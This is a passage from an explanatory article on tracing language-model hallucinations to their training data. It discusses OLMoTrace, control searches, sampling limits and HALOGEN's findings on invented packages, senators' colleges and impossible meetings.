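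GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then did the same task. It gave slightly lower scores (1.73 and 1.28) but ranked the documents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. Its ratings guided several changes to the tool, including the switch from keeping the longest matches to keeping those with the lowest span unigram probability. That change alone raised the share of first documents rated 2 or 3 from 57.1 to 64.3 percent.

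In the final version, GPT-4o gave the first document an average relevance score of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. It rated 63.3 percent of the first documents (62 of 98) as relevant, and 55.1 percent of the top five. No human rated this version. The researchers also appear to have tuned the tool on the same conversations they used to score it, so it may do a little worse on new ones.

These scores measure only topic, so a page that puts Varnholt's birth in Trondheim and a page that puts it in Bergen would both score 3 for a response about her birthplace. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often the tool finds the source of a false claim. Even when judged only on topic, more than a third of the first documents were off topic or too general.

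### What a highlight means for a false claim

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 Think for a conference biography of himself and trying OLMoTrace on the response. The model's written reasoning contained two false claims, that he was a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and that he was an employee of Anthropic. The documents OLMoTrace found were unrelated to him. One, about a man named Matt Hall, matched the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". Another shared a phrase about the "societal implications of technology".

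The second step can rank a long stock phrase above a shorter one that might contain the false claim, because it favors phrases whose word frequencies have a lower product. Eight ordinary words that each make up a thousandth of the corpus have a product of 10⁻²⁴. A name that makes up a billionth of the corpus, together with three words that each make up a hundredth, has a product of 10⁻¹⁵.

Text without a highlight may still be in the training data, so a missing highlight doesn't show that the model invented the text. Most text without a highlight did match something in the first step but was dropped in the second. A false claim of six words could occur in the corpus exactly as the model wrote it and still have no highlight. Searching for a particular claim directly is a better way to check whether it is there.

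When OLMoTrace highlights false words, the user still has to read the matching documents. In one example from Liu and colleagues, it highlights the true statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair and shows ten training documents containing those words. It also gives the web address for most pretraining documents, so the user can judge the source. Liu and colleagues warn that words can mislead out of context and that some sites are unreliable. A popular mistake about the Space Needle would also be highlighted and shown with ten documents.

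The OLMoTrace paper tells readers not to treat the matched documents as causes of the response, supporting evidence for it, or citations. In an interview for The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*, Jiacheng Liu, the tool's lead researcher, calls the matches associations and mentions an irrelevant document about the Soviet Union that turned up because it shared a phrase with the response. Ai2 (2025), however, describes the tool in a December newsletter as tracing outputs "back to their source". The paper's wording is more accurate because the search compares strings of text and never examines the model's weights.

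An arithmetic example reported by GeekWire shows why it matters to distinguish a matching document from the cause of a response. Anthropic had studied how its Claude model adds 36 and 59, and had described internal processes that compute the sum. Ai2's researchers found the same problem with its answer, 95, several times in their own training data, and GeekWire suggests that Claude may have repeated an answer it had seen. The matches don't establish this, because Ai2's corpus is only a proxy for Claude's training data, and a model that has seen a sum may still be able to work it out. Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads language research at Ai2, was more cautious: "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

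### Errors that Ai2 traced to its own data

Liu also told GeekWire that some of the models' false claims come from training documents that "just contain wrong things" and "ended up misleading the model". He was speaking from cases that Ai2's researchers had come across, but the article gives no count of them, so his remark does not help to estimate how common such errors are. The tool also cannot establish by itself that these documents caused the false claims.

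Ai2's best published case is a model's false claim about its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data. HKUST Library's guide *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* reports that OLMo 2 13B Instruct wrongly gave its cutoff as August 2023. OLMoTrace found that date in the post-training data, and Ai2 used the finding to refine the 32B model. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* also reports that the error came from examples used in fine-tuning, which is part of post-training. Liu told VentureBeat that the tool had shown that some of the OLMo 2 post-training data was of poor quality.

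This match is much better evidence than the match on a stock phrase in Willison's biography. The matching text contained the false part of the answer, and it came from a small set of examples that teach the model how to respond. The model is also unlikely to have learned a statement about its own cutoff from ordinary web pages. If the examples gave a date that was correct for some other model, the error would still count as a repetition. A firm test of the cause would compare two versions of the 13B model that differ only in those examples. Comparing it with the 32B model would not isolate their effect, because the two models also differ in size.

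### When small changes break a match

Exact matching can also miss the source of reused code if its identifiers (the names of variables and functions) have changed, and programmers and models often rename them. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. They took fragments from 100,000 pieces of public code and tested whether OLMoTrace could find each fragment's source. To imitate renaming, they picked out words of at least four letters that occurred at least three times in a fragment, and gave each word a 20 percent chance of being replaced throughout by a random string.

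HybridSourceTracker's developers compared it with OLMoTrace. HybridSourceTracker uses a neural network to select 100 pieces of code similar to the code fragment being traced, then ranks them by the number of short character sequences they share with it. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, given here as percentages. Each search scores 1 if the true source comes first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on, and these scores are then averaged.

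| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

A seven-token code fragment rarely includes a renamed identifier, so OLMoTrace can match the whole fragment. A longer fragment usually includes several, and each one splits the match. This leaves short runs of tokens that many programs share, and OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first. HybridSourceTracker compares many small pieces, so a renamed identifier affects only the pieces that contain it.

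Gurioli and colleagues call this test preliminary. The renaming was artificial, and the fragments came from the corpus instead of from a model. The two columns also may not be perfectly comparable, since HybridSourceTracker's scores come from a test that altered only half the fragments, while OLMoTrace's seem to come from altered fragments alone. This difference probably matters little, because HybridSourceTracker lost only 4 points in a separate test when the chance of replacing a word rose from 10 to 60 percent.

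OLMoTrace can miss the source of a claim when the model replaces a name with a description. If a web page contains "Varnholt was born in Bergen" and the model writes "the cartographer was born in Bergen", the longest match is only "was born in Bergen", which appears in thousands of biographies. OLMoTrace would show at most ten of them, chosen at random, and the page about Varnholt would probably not be among them.

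## How a match becomes a verdict on a false claim

A page that mentions both Varnholt and Bergen may not give Bergen as her birthplace, so researchers can't reach a verdict from a match alone. They also have to choose what to search for, read the results, and allow for what the search missed.

### From a response to a verdict

A response usually mixes true and false statements, so the first step is to split it into single facts. Suppose the model wrote, "Edda Varnholt, born in Bergen in 1871, mapped the fjords of western Norway." The sentence gives a birthplace, a year of birth and an achievement, and only the birthplace is false. A search of the training data for the whole sentence would probably find nothing, which could make a widely copied mistake look like something the model made up.

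Ravichander and colleagues use a script to extract package names from code and use the language model GPT-3.5 to break summaries into facts. Min and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples to find names. On new sentences, it found 87 percent of the names it should have, so it missed about one in eight before any search began.

Each fact then needs checking against a reference, such as the official index of Python packages. Where no such list exists, a language model often does the checking. On three of Ravichander and colleagues' tasks, a model's verdicts matched human ones 83 to 92 percent of the time. Errors at that rate can distort the results of the search that follows. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 claims are false and the checker is right 90 percent of the time. It will flag 9 of the 10 false claims, but also 9 of the 90 true ones. Half of the 18 claims passed on to the search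 are then true, and because true claims tend to have many matches, the model will appear to repeat its corpus's errors far more often than it does.

The researcher writes each false claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Varnholt, was born in, Bergen). Changing the object to Trondheim gives the correct version. A sentence may need more than one triple. Min and colleagues' program turns "Coulson Wallop's father, Nigel Wallop, studied at Eton College" into one triple about the father and another about the school. The triples supply search terms that don't depend on the model's wording.

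Researchers should search equally hard for the false and correct versions of a claim. A researcher who tries ten phrasings for Bergen and only one for Trondheim will classify too many errors as repetitions and too few as misrecalls.

The next step is to read a sample of the hits and check whether each one entails the claim. A passage entails a claim if a reader who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. "Varnholt, a native of Bergen" entails the false claim, but "Varnholt grew up in Bergen" does not, since she could have moved there as a baby.

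The search results for the two versions place the error in one of the four cells described earlier: repetition, misrecall, both, or fabrication. When the search finds neither version, "no source found" is a safer label than "fabrication" until the researcher knows how much the search tends to miss.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, but no such technique exists. The writers probably meant scanning electron microscopy, which forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers scientific misconduct, reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on wastewater and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested that the phrase came from a two-column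 article published in 1959. The word "vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right one, so software that reads straight across the page would join them.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) trace the phrase from language models back toward such a scan. They identified two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews* whose digitized text runs the columns together. They then gave several models snippets of these papers to see whether they would continue with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. The error was still there in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

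The researchers compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl, the public web archive, was the "most likely vector". Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* says the team has "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory, which is too strong. The scans contain the run-together text and the models produce the phrase, but the link between them is an inference. Snoswell and colleagues do not report finding the phrase in Common Crawl, and they note that most researchers lack the computing power to work with an archive that size. Freethink explains that the team could name Common Crawl only because OpenAI had listed it as a source for GPT-3.

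Finding the scans in the archive would be some evidence that GPT-3 was trained on them, but not proof. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that GPT-3 used a filtered version of Common Crawl containing 410 billion tokens. The filter may have removed the scans.

The comparison with GPT-2 is also confounded by model size. GPT-3 had different training data and more than a hundred times as many weights, and larger models generally memorize more. GPT-2 could have been trained on the same scans and failed to retain the phrase.

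Another possible source of the phrase is a mistranslation from Persian. Readers of Retraction Watch's article pointed out that the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and many of the papers have Iranian authors. Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, and attribute it to this translation error. Both papers predate GPT-3's release in 2020, so the model could have learned the phrase from them.

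GPT-3's completions of the old papers do support the scans as the source, because a model that had learned the phrase only from Iranian abstracts would be less likely to produce it in the middle of 1950s bacteriology. A stronger test would also use passages from similar papers with clean scans as prompts. If GPT-3 produced "vegetative electron microscopy" there too, its completions of the original prompts would be poor evidence that it had been trained on those two scans.

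The most likely verdict is both repetition and misrecall. The scans contain the same words with a different meaning, the Iranian papers use the phrase as the name of a technique, and "scanning electron microscopy" must be common in any web corpus. No one has tested whether any of these documents caused GPT-3's answer.

Even the reference check was open to dispute. Elsevier, which had published the phrase in a 2024 paper, first told Retraction Watch that an editor accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", though the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues, but anyone who had checked the phrase against the journal before then would have marked it as correct.

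### Hits that do not make the claim

Searching a recent web corpus for "vegetative electron microscopy" would probably turn up the garbled scans, papers that use the phrase in earnest, and news reports explaining that it is nonsense. A matching document may also quote a claim without endorsing it, as when a quiz lists Bergen among the wrong answers, or tell it as a joke. According to Freethink, the news site 404 Media traced Google's AI-generated advice to put glue on pizza to a joke posted on Reddit.

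Denials and jokes count as repetitions under the definition given earlier, but they do not show that many of the corpus's writers believe the claim. A study should therefore count the hits that assert the claim separately from those that contain it without asserting it. Unrelated uses belong in neither count. For example, a page about Varnholt's exhibition in Bergen contains both names but no claim about where she was born.

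In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched training corpora for pairs of terms from 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They compared how often documents support such claims with how often they refute them, and found that a "non-negligible portion" support them. Counting every document with both terms would overstate the support, because some of those documents refute the claim.

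Medical abbreviations cause a similar problem, since "CA" can stand for cancer or California. To estimate how many documents connect an abbreviation with its meaning, Jia and colleagues took up to 500 documents containing both, had GPT-4o pick out the relevant ones, and multiplied the relevant share by the total number of hits. The same calculation works for false claims. If a search returns 20,000 hits and 3 percent of the sampled documents contain the claim that Varnholt was born in Bergen, the corpus has about 600 such documents.

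A model can also state the wrong relation between two names that do occur together in the corpus. Min and colleagues examined false sentences that their check, which looks only for the two names, had failed to flag. In 59 to 68 percent of them, the model had made this error.

Automatic judges make it practical to check thousands of hits, but they can accept evidence that doesn't fully support a claim. *VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a method for checking generated text against source documents, gives examples from a review of the method's errors. The judge, GPT-4o, accepted a claim that a character named Charlie was eager to reunite with her husband Harry because the evidence showed that she was eager to reunite with Harry, but it did not show that he was her husband. It also accepted evidence about NATO's member states as support for a claim about NATO itself.

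In tracing, this kind of leniency means that a page that nearly makes the false claim is counted as a source for it, and the risk grows with the number of hits. If a judge accepts 5 percent of irrelevant passages and its mistakes are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of accepting at least one of ten irrelevant hits, and a 95 percent chance with 60. A person should therefore read every passage the judge accepts, at least when a single one would decide the verdict.

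### Claims that a search misses

A search can miss documents that paraphrase the claim, use different spellings or are written in another language. Researchers can easily avoid some of these misses by listing a person's pen names and former names, translating the claim, and trying several ways of expressing the relation.

A document can also convey a fact without using the expected words. Doctors write "fx" for "fracture", and a clinical note may never spell the word out. Jia and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from documents containing only the abbreviation, and used whichever estimate was higher. In a biography, "Her parents ran a bakery in Bergen, and she was born above the shop" entails the false claim about Varnholt, but a search for "born in Bergen" would miss it. The sentence doesn't contain her name either, so the researcher has to search a window wide enough to include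 an earlier mention of it.

Some sources are missing from every index. Common Crawl is often described as a copy of the whole web, but *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes its main crawl engineer as saying this is "absolutely not true." The engineer also said that it covers a very small share of existing web addresses. A developer may have added licensed books or other pages to the training data that Common Crawl never collected.

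The model's own answers can be another source of false claims. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model writes many answers, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often depends only on the final answer, so the training also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning that led to it. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models remember these statements. They trained six open models, including Olmo 3 7B Think, on trivia questions and questions about stories, and collected false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer. They made each statement one of four options in a multiple-choice question, and compared how often the model chose it before and after being trained on it.

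After training, the models chose their own false statements 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements they had made about questions left out of training. Models retained a false statement about equally well whether or not they had later retracted it in the same reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing an option on a test is different from making the claim unprompted in an ordinary answer, but they found that the models' probability of generating the false statements also rose.

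A false claim labeled a "fabrication" may still have been learned during training. For example, a model may invent Varnholt's birthplace during training, receive a reward because the rest of its answer is right, and so learn the invented birthplace. Even a perfect search of a complete index of the pretraining corpus would not find the source.

Researchers can measure some of these misses by testing the search on claims they know are in the corpus. They could pick 100 pages at random, reword one fact from each, and run the whole procedure on those facts. If it finds the sources of 70, it probably misses about 30 percent of similar claims. A study that found sources for 28 percent of a model's false claims could then estimate that the corpus contains sources for about 40 percent, provided its matches were all genuine. This test cannot detect sources that are missing from the index, and facts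 from random pages may be easier to find than false claims.

### How many hits to read

A search for two common names can return far more documents than anyone will read, so researchers read a sample. Ravichander and colleagues, for example, read ten documents for some of the claims they traced. If 5 percent of the hits contain the false claim, a random sample of ten will include no document that contains it about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a researcher would then wrongly conclude that the claim is absent.

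The table gives the chance of missing the claim for other shares and sample sizes, assuming random sampling from a large number of hits and a reader who makes no mistakes.

| Share of hits that make the false claim | 10 hits read | 60 hits read | 500 hits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 55% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 61% |

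Reading ten hits is enough to find a claim that most of the hits make, but not one that only a minority make. If none of the ten makes the claim, the researcher can only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that it appears in more than about 26 percent of the hits. If none of 500 makes it, the limit falls to 0.6 percent.

A small share can still be a large number of documents. If 100,000 pages in the training data mention both a politician and a city, and 1 percent of them wrongly give the city as the politician's birthplace, then 1,000 pages contain the error. A random sample of ten pages would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time. Small samples are therefore most misleading for famous people, whose names appear on many pages for other reasons.

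An alternative to reading more hits is to narrow the search to pages that have the two names within a sentence or two of the word "born". This should raise the share of hits that make the claim, though it will miss some paraphrases. Removing duplicates before sampling also helps, because ten copies of one news story provide no more information than one.

Sampling also biases the judgment of where an error came from. The correct version is usually more common than the false one, so a small sample is more likely to include it. Someone who reads ten hits for each version will therefore tend to classify errors as misrecalls when they are both misrecalls and repetitions.

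### When the corpus is a proxy

All these calculations assume that the searchable text is the text the model was trained on. With a proxy corpus, the researcher also has to guess how much the proxy overlaps with the training data. Suppose each page in the training data has a 50% chance of being in the proxy. A false claim that was on one page will be missing from the proxy half the time, while one that was on ten independent pages will be missing only about once in a thousand cases.

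A proxy corpus may overlap very little with a model's actual training data. Ravichander and colleagues used OpenWebText as a proxy for the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenWebText is 38 gigabytes, or roughly 9.5 billion tokens at about four characters per token. The filtered Common Crawl text for GPT-3, an older model, had 410 billion tokens. A claim's absence from OpenWebText is therefore very weak evidence that either model made it up.

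A proxy can also contain pages written after the model was trained, and some of those pages may have gotten the error from a language model. Snoswell and colleagues report that "vegetative electron microscopy" became more common in the 2020s, when language models were coming into use. If a researcher used a 2025 crawl as a proxy for GPT-3's training data, some of the matching papers might contain the phrase because a model helped write them. Checking the date of each page would catch many such cases.

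Min and colleagues make the best case for proxies, arguing that large web corpora share many sources, so counts from one should be a good guide to another. Their system looks up information when the names in a question are rare in the OLMo 2 corpus, or when two names in the model's answer never occur together there. On one set of questions that require several facts, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 50.0 percent with this system, against 35.9 percent with the best competing method. That gain of 14.1 points was larger than the 7 to 12 points gained by OLMo 2 models, which were trained on that corpus.

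That result shows that a proxy can help predict when a model needs to look something up. A name that is rare in one web corpus is probably rare in another, and a wrong prediction only leads to an unnecessary search. Tracing requires a closer proxy because the verdict may depend on a single page.

### The control search

Even with a matched corpus and careful reading, a match rate is hard to interpret alone. If a study finds that 40 percent of a model's false claims have a match in its training data, the model may have learned fewer than 40 percent of them there. A corpus of trillions of tokens contains an enormous number of false statements, and a search may also return false matches, so some claims would match even if the model had made them up.

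A control search shows how many matches turn up for false claims that the model did not make. The researcher writes control claims that are as plausible as the model's and puts them through the same search, sampling and judge. For Varnholt, a control claim might place her birth in Stavanger, another city on Norway's west coast. Ideally, the judge should not know which claims came from the model.

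The table shows how the control changes the conclusion. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Model's false claims with a match | Control claims with a match | Difference | Estimated share with matches beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 40% | 35% | 5 points | 8% |
| Case 2 | 40% | 5% | 35 points | 37% |

In case 1, nearly all the matches are of a kind that any plausible false claim would produce. In case 2, the claims the model made are eight times as likely to have a match as those it didn't make, which suggests a real connection to the corpus.

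The last column comes from a simple calculation. Let s be the share of the model's false claims that match because of a real connection, and suppose the rest match at the control rate, c. The total match rate is then m = s + (1 − s) × c, so s = (m − c) / (1 − c). In case 1, s is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8 percent.

Small studies can't distinguish case 1 from no connection. With 100 claims in each group, the difference of 5 points has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Each group would need about 700 claims before we could begin to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. The difference in case 2 would be clear with 100 claims in each group.

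Choosing the control claims is the difficult part. If they are too far-fetched, they will have few matches, and the model's claims will look more connected to the corpus than they are. Replacing Bergen with a tiny village would have this effect, because far fewer pages mention the village. Taking controls from the model's second choices can make its claims look less connected than they are. If Stavanger was one of those choices because a page in the corpus gave it as Varnholt's birthplace, the control would also reflect the training data. A reasonable compromise is to choose places that are about as common in the corpus as the model's answer, and to check that none of the resulting claims is true.

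Atmakuru and Goyal used such a control, a comparison group of false statements by the same models about similar questions left out of training. Without it, the rise of 4.83 points could have come from a general effect of training, such as models becoming more confident in all their answers. The near-zero rise in the comparison group makes that explanation unlikely.

Ravichander and colleagues report match rates for invented software packages without a control, so it is unclear how often other plausible package names would have matched. Zhang and colleagues found that the frequency of an answer's word sequences in RedPajama, by itself, only weakly predicts whether the answer is false.

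Even with a good control, a match rate may be high because people and models make the same mistakes for the same reasons. If a biographer who is unsure where a Norwegian cartographer was born tends to guess Bergen, and a model does the same, the error will appear both on web pages and in the model's answers. Stavanger will appear in neither, so the control will show a large difference even if the model would have answered Bergen without training on those pages.

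## What tracing found for packages, senators, meetings and summaries

Ravichander and colleagues devised Types A, B and C (misrecall, repetition and fabrication) to classify the errors models made on their benchmark, HALOGEN. It has 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, from writing Python programs to summarizing news. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, five versions of Meta's Llama and the first OLMo. Error rates depended heavily on the task. GPT-4 got 4 percent of its software packages wrong, but 86 percent of the facts in its answers to yes-or-no questions that also asked for a justification.

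The researchers then used WIMBD, the Elasticsearch toolkit, to look for the sources of several kinds of error. For software packages, they searched for OLMo's errors in Dolma, Llama's in C4, and GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's in OpenWebText. Of these, only Dolma is a matched corpus.

### Invented software packages

A Python program loads other people's code with an import line, such as `import numpy`. HALOGEN has 1,085 prompts that ask for such programs, based on questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. A script collected the imported names and looked them up in PyPI, the official index of Python packages, and then in the documentation of Python's standard library. It counted a name as invented if neither listed it. The researchers then checked whether each invented name occurred in the corpus.

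| Model | Corpus | Invented names found | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 | 38% | 28–50% |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 | 43% | 31–57% |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 | 45% | 33–58% |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 | 51% | 39–63% |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42–75% |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 | 72% | 54–85% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 | 42% | 28–58% |
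| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 | 52% | 33–70% |

The table counts each name once, however often the model used it. OLMo's 149 invented imports used 73 different names, while Llama-3-70B's 100 used 29. If the names a model repeats are also the most common in its training data, the share of invented imports with a match would be higher than the share of names with a match.

For five names per model, Ravichander and colleagues read the matching documents to see how the name was used there. They found several explanations:

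- the name belongs to a local file in the same project;
- PyPI lists the package under a different name;
- the package is deprecated, meaning its developers no longer recommend it;
- the name is a class or function inside another package;
- the program is in a language other than Python.

In most of these cases, the document contains no mistake. A programmer who writes `import my_class` has a file called my_class.py in the same folder, so the line works there. It fails when a model puts it in a program for someone who doesn't have the file. This still counts as a repetition, but removing errors from the corpus wouldn't prevent it.

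Some of the "invented" names may not be errors in the model's answer either. `your_module` and `your_project_directory` look like placeholders for the user to replace. `rest_framework` is the correct import name for a package that PyPI lists as djangorestframework, so a program that uses it can run. The paper gives five example names for Llama-3-70B, the model with the highest match rate. One is the placeholder `yourapp`, and the other four belong to real software, including two robotics packages that programmers normally get from outside PyPI. A web corpus would naturally contain names like these, which may help explain why the Llama-3 models have higher match rates than the Llama-2 models, with about half as many flagged names.

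### How the reference list changes the count

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how much correct import names can inflate the count of invented packages. He tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, each on nearly 40,000 programming prompts split evenly between Python and JavaScript. Early versions of his paper counted these names as inventions, and they made up 10 to 14 percent of each model's flagged mentions. After removing them and making several smaller corrections, he found that the models invented 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned. That is about a fifth lower than his earlier estimates and similar to the rate for the best commercial models of 2024.

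A reference list can also make a wrong name look right. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged package names 179 times in the output of models small enough to run on a user's computer. Half of these flags were for names that existed on PyPI, including `pil` and `skimage`, which resemble the names of the well-known libraries Pillow and scikit-image. HALOGEN's script would have accepted these names because it only checked whether a name existed.

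HALOGEN avoids one common mistake by checking the standard library. According to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), omitting that check would have raised the measured error rate for Python from 24.7 to 32.3 percent. The date of the package list matters too, since someone may register a package after a model invents its name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore uses release dates to determine which packages existed at a given time.

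### Later clues about where package names come from

These later package studies measure how often models invent names, and some look for patterns in the names, but they do not trace them to a corpus. Churilov found 104 names that all five models he tested invented. He suggests that tutorials and forum posts may call a package by an informal name, which would then appear in the web data every model developer collects. Alternatively, the models may extend a naming convention too far and independently arrive at the same plausible name.

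The names would be repetitions under the first explanation and fabrications under the second. Churilov cannot tell which is right. Searching for the names in a public corpus would help, even if the corpus is only a proxy for the training data, but he withholds most of the names because an attacker could register malicious packages under them.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, looked for clues in the invented names themselves. Of 48,494 references to crates, as packages are called in the Rust programming language, 22 percent were to crates that did not exist. About 45 percent of the invented crates were real modules that the model had mistaken for separate crates, such as `thread` from the standard library. Among the other names that came up more than ten times, 38.9 percent clearly belonged to another language or platform. Both patterns resemble explanations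 that Ravichander and colleagues found by reading documents.

An invented crate's name alone is weak evidence of where it came from. Five of the ten most common invented crates look like standard Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as `thashset` for HashSet. The extraction script may have misread a tab character as a "t", in which case the model never wrote those names.

Dates can sometimes rule out a misrecall without any search. A model can't misrecall the owner of a code repository that did not exist when its training data was collected. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models named the wrong owner in 0.9 percent of cases for public repositories from before 2019, and in 92.4 percent for those published in 2025. The researchers attribute the gap to whether the repositories were in the training data.

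The models also gave an average of about 30 different addresses for each recent repository and 1.4 for each old one. This is consistent with guessing, since a model repeating a mistake from a page would probably give the same wrong answer each time. The older repositories may also have been better known, which would exaggerate the gap.

### Meetings that could not have happened

For another HALOGEN task, Ravichander and colleagues listed 400 notable people and made 1,500 pairs whose lifetimes did not overlap. They asked each model to describe the "famous meeting" between the people in each pair. Falcon-40B wrote that the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani, a missionary who died in 1930, had met in the early 1960s as writers for a television show and remained lifelong friends.

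The researchers traced 100 such errors each for OLMo, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. They counted an error as a repetition if both names occurred in the same document, as a misrecall if the corpus gave both people's birth and death dates in documents that also named them, and as a fabrication if those dates were missing for either person. They report the counts in a chart and conclude that the names rarely shared a document for any of the models.

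This test for repetition is lenient because it counts any document that names both people, even an encyclopedia or a list of birthdays that doesn't claim they met. A low count is therefore good evidence that the models weren't repeating stories about these meetings. It is weaker evidence about other false claims, since few documents would mention both a comedian and a missionary from different eras anyway.

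The three categories also leave out the prompt, the most obvious source of the error. The user asserts that the meeting took place, and the model either accepts this or objects. Llama-2-13B accepted 410 of the meetings, while the 7B and 70B versions accepted 4 and 1. All three had the same pretraining data, so a difference in the corpus can't explain the gap. Their post-training is a more likely cause.

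"Misrecall" also has an unusual meaning here, since the corpus is unlikely to say that Rivers and Stefani never met. At best, it contains their dates, which the model has to compare. A model could recall all four dates correctly and still accept the question's premise that they met.

### Senators' colleges

HALOGEN includes questions such as whether any US senator who represented Kentucky studied at the University of Pennsylvania. The model must first answer yes or no, then name the senator if it answered yes. The correct answer is always no. Mixtral, one of the models tested, answered yes and named John Breckinridge, which falsely implies that he studied there.

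Ravichander and colleagues analyzed 500 instances from OLMo and the five Llama models. They took each senator's actual college from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and used these tests:

- **Misrecall:** the corpus has a Wikipedia article that gives the correct college.
- **Repetition:** the senator's name occurs with the wrong college, and a sample of ten documents supports the false claim.
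- **Fabrication:** the senator's name never occurs in a document with either college.

When the Llama models named the wrong college for a senator, C4 commonly contained the correct one, so the models had probably been trained on the right answer. C4 is only a proxy for their training data, but that matters less than usual here because nearly any large English training set includes Wikipedia.

The tests detect misrecall more easily than repetition. One Wikipedia article is enough to classify an error as misrecall, and most senators have one. To classify an error as repetition, the false claim has to appear in a sample of only ten documents. The results are therefore good evidence that correct information was available, but weaker evidence that false information was rare.

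The form of the question may also cause errors that look like failures of memory. Once a model has answered yes, any name it gives will be wrong. It might have named Breckinridge's college correctly if asked where he studied. Asking each model that direct question would separate facts it had failed to learn from facts it had learned but did not use.

### Summaries and simplified texts

In a summary, an error is any statement that the article does not support, so errors can come from misreading the article as well as from the training data. Given an article about a fire that killed 4 workers and injured 45, a model might write that the fire killed 45. It might also add something the article never mentions. Llama-3-8B once summarized a story about the game show host Bob Barker as a set of reviews of the Netflix series *Daredevil*.

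Ravichander and colleagues read 100 unsupported statements from the models that did best at summarizing. In 83 percent, the model had misread the article, and in the other 17 percent it had added outside information. Most errors of this kind can therefore be explained without a source in the training data. OLMo made 11 of the 17 additions, so the researchers examined 50 more of its errors and found that 46 percent were additions.

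That comes to 23 additions, of which 20 contained a fact specific enough to trace. The researchers read ten relevant pretraining documents for each fact and found no evidence for any of them. Ten documents are too few to show that a claim is absent from the data, but finding nothing for all 20 makes it unlikely that OLMo was often repeating widespread claims.

Models also made errors when they rewrote difficult texts in simpler language. In a sample of 100 errors, about half added information, about half replaced information from the original, and a few deleted information in a way that changed the meaning. The researchers could check the invented terms in 49 of the statements, and in 32 of those (65.3 percent) the terms occurred in the pretraining data.

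A term can appear in the training data without the false claim appearing there. For example, if a model changes "Lehto" to "Schumacher" in a text about a racing driver, any large corpus will certainly contain the new name. It is more surprising that a third of the terms were missing.

### Why the results cannot be averaged

| Error | Sample | What counted as a source | Was a source found? |
|---|---|---|---|
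| Invented packages | 25 to 73 names per model | the name occurs in the corpus | for 38 to 72% of names |
| Simplified texts | 49 statements | the invented term occurs in the corpus | for 65% |
| Impossible meetings | 100 per model, three models | both people's names occur in one document | rarely |
| Senators' colleges | 500 instances, six models | ten sampled documents support the false claim | the correct college was commonly present |
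| Additions to summaries | 20 facts added by OLMo | ten relevant documents contain evidence for the fact | never |

The match rates are high for packages and simplified texts, where a match required only a single name or term. They are low for meetings and additions to summaries, where a match required two names together or evidence for the fact. The models may have repeated their training data more often in some tasks than in others, but the different matching criteria alone could produce much of this pattern. Averaging the rows would not estimate the share of false claims that repeat the training data.

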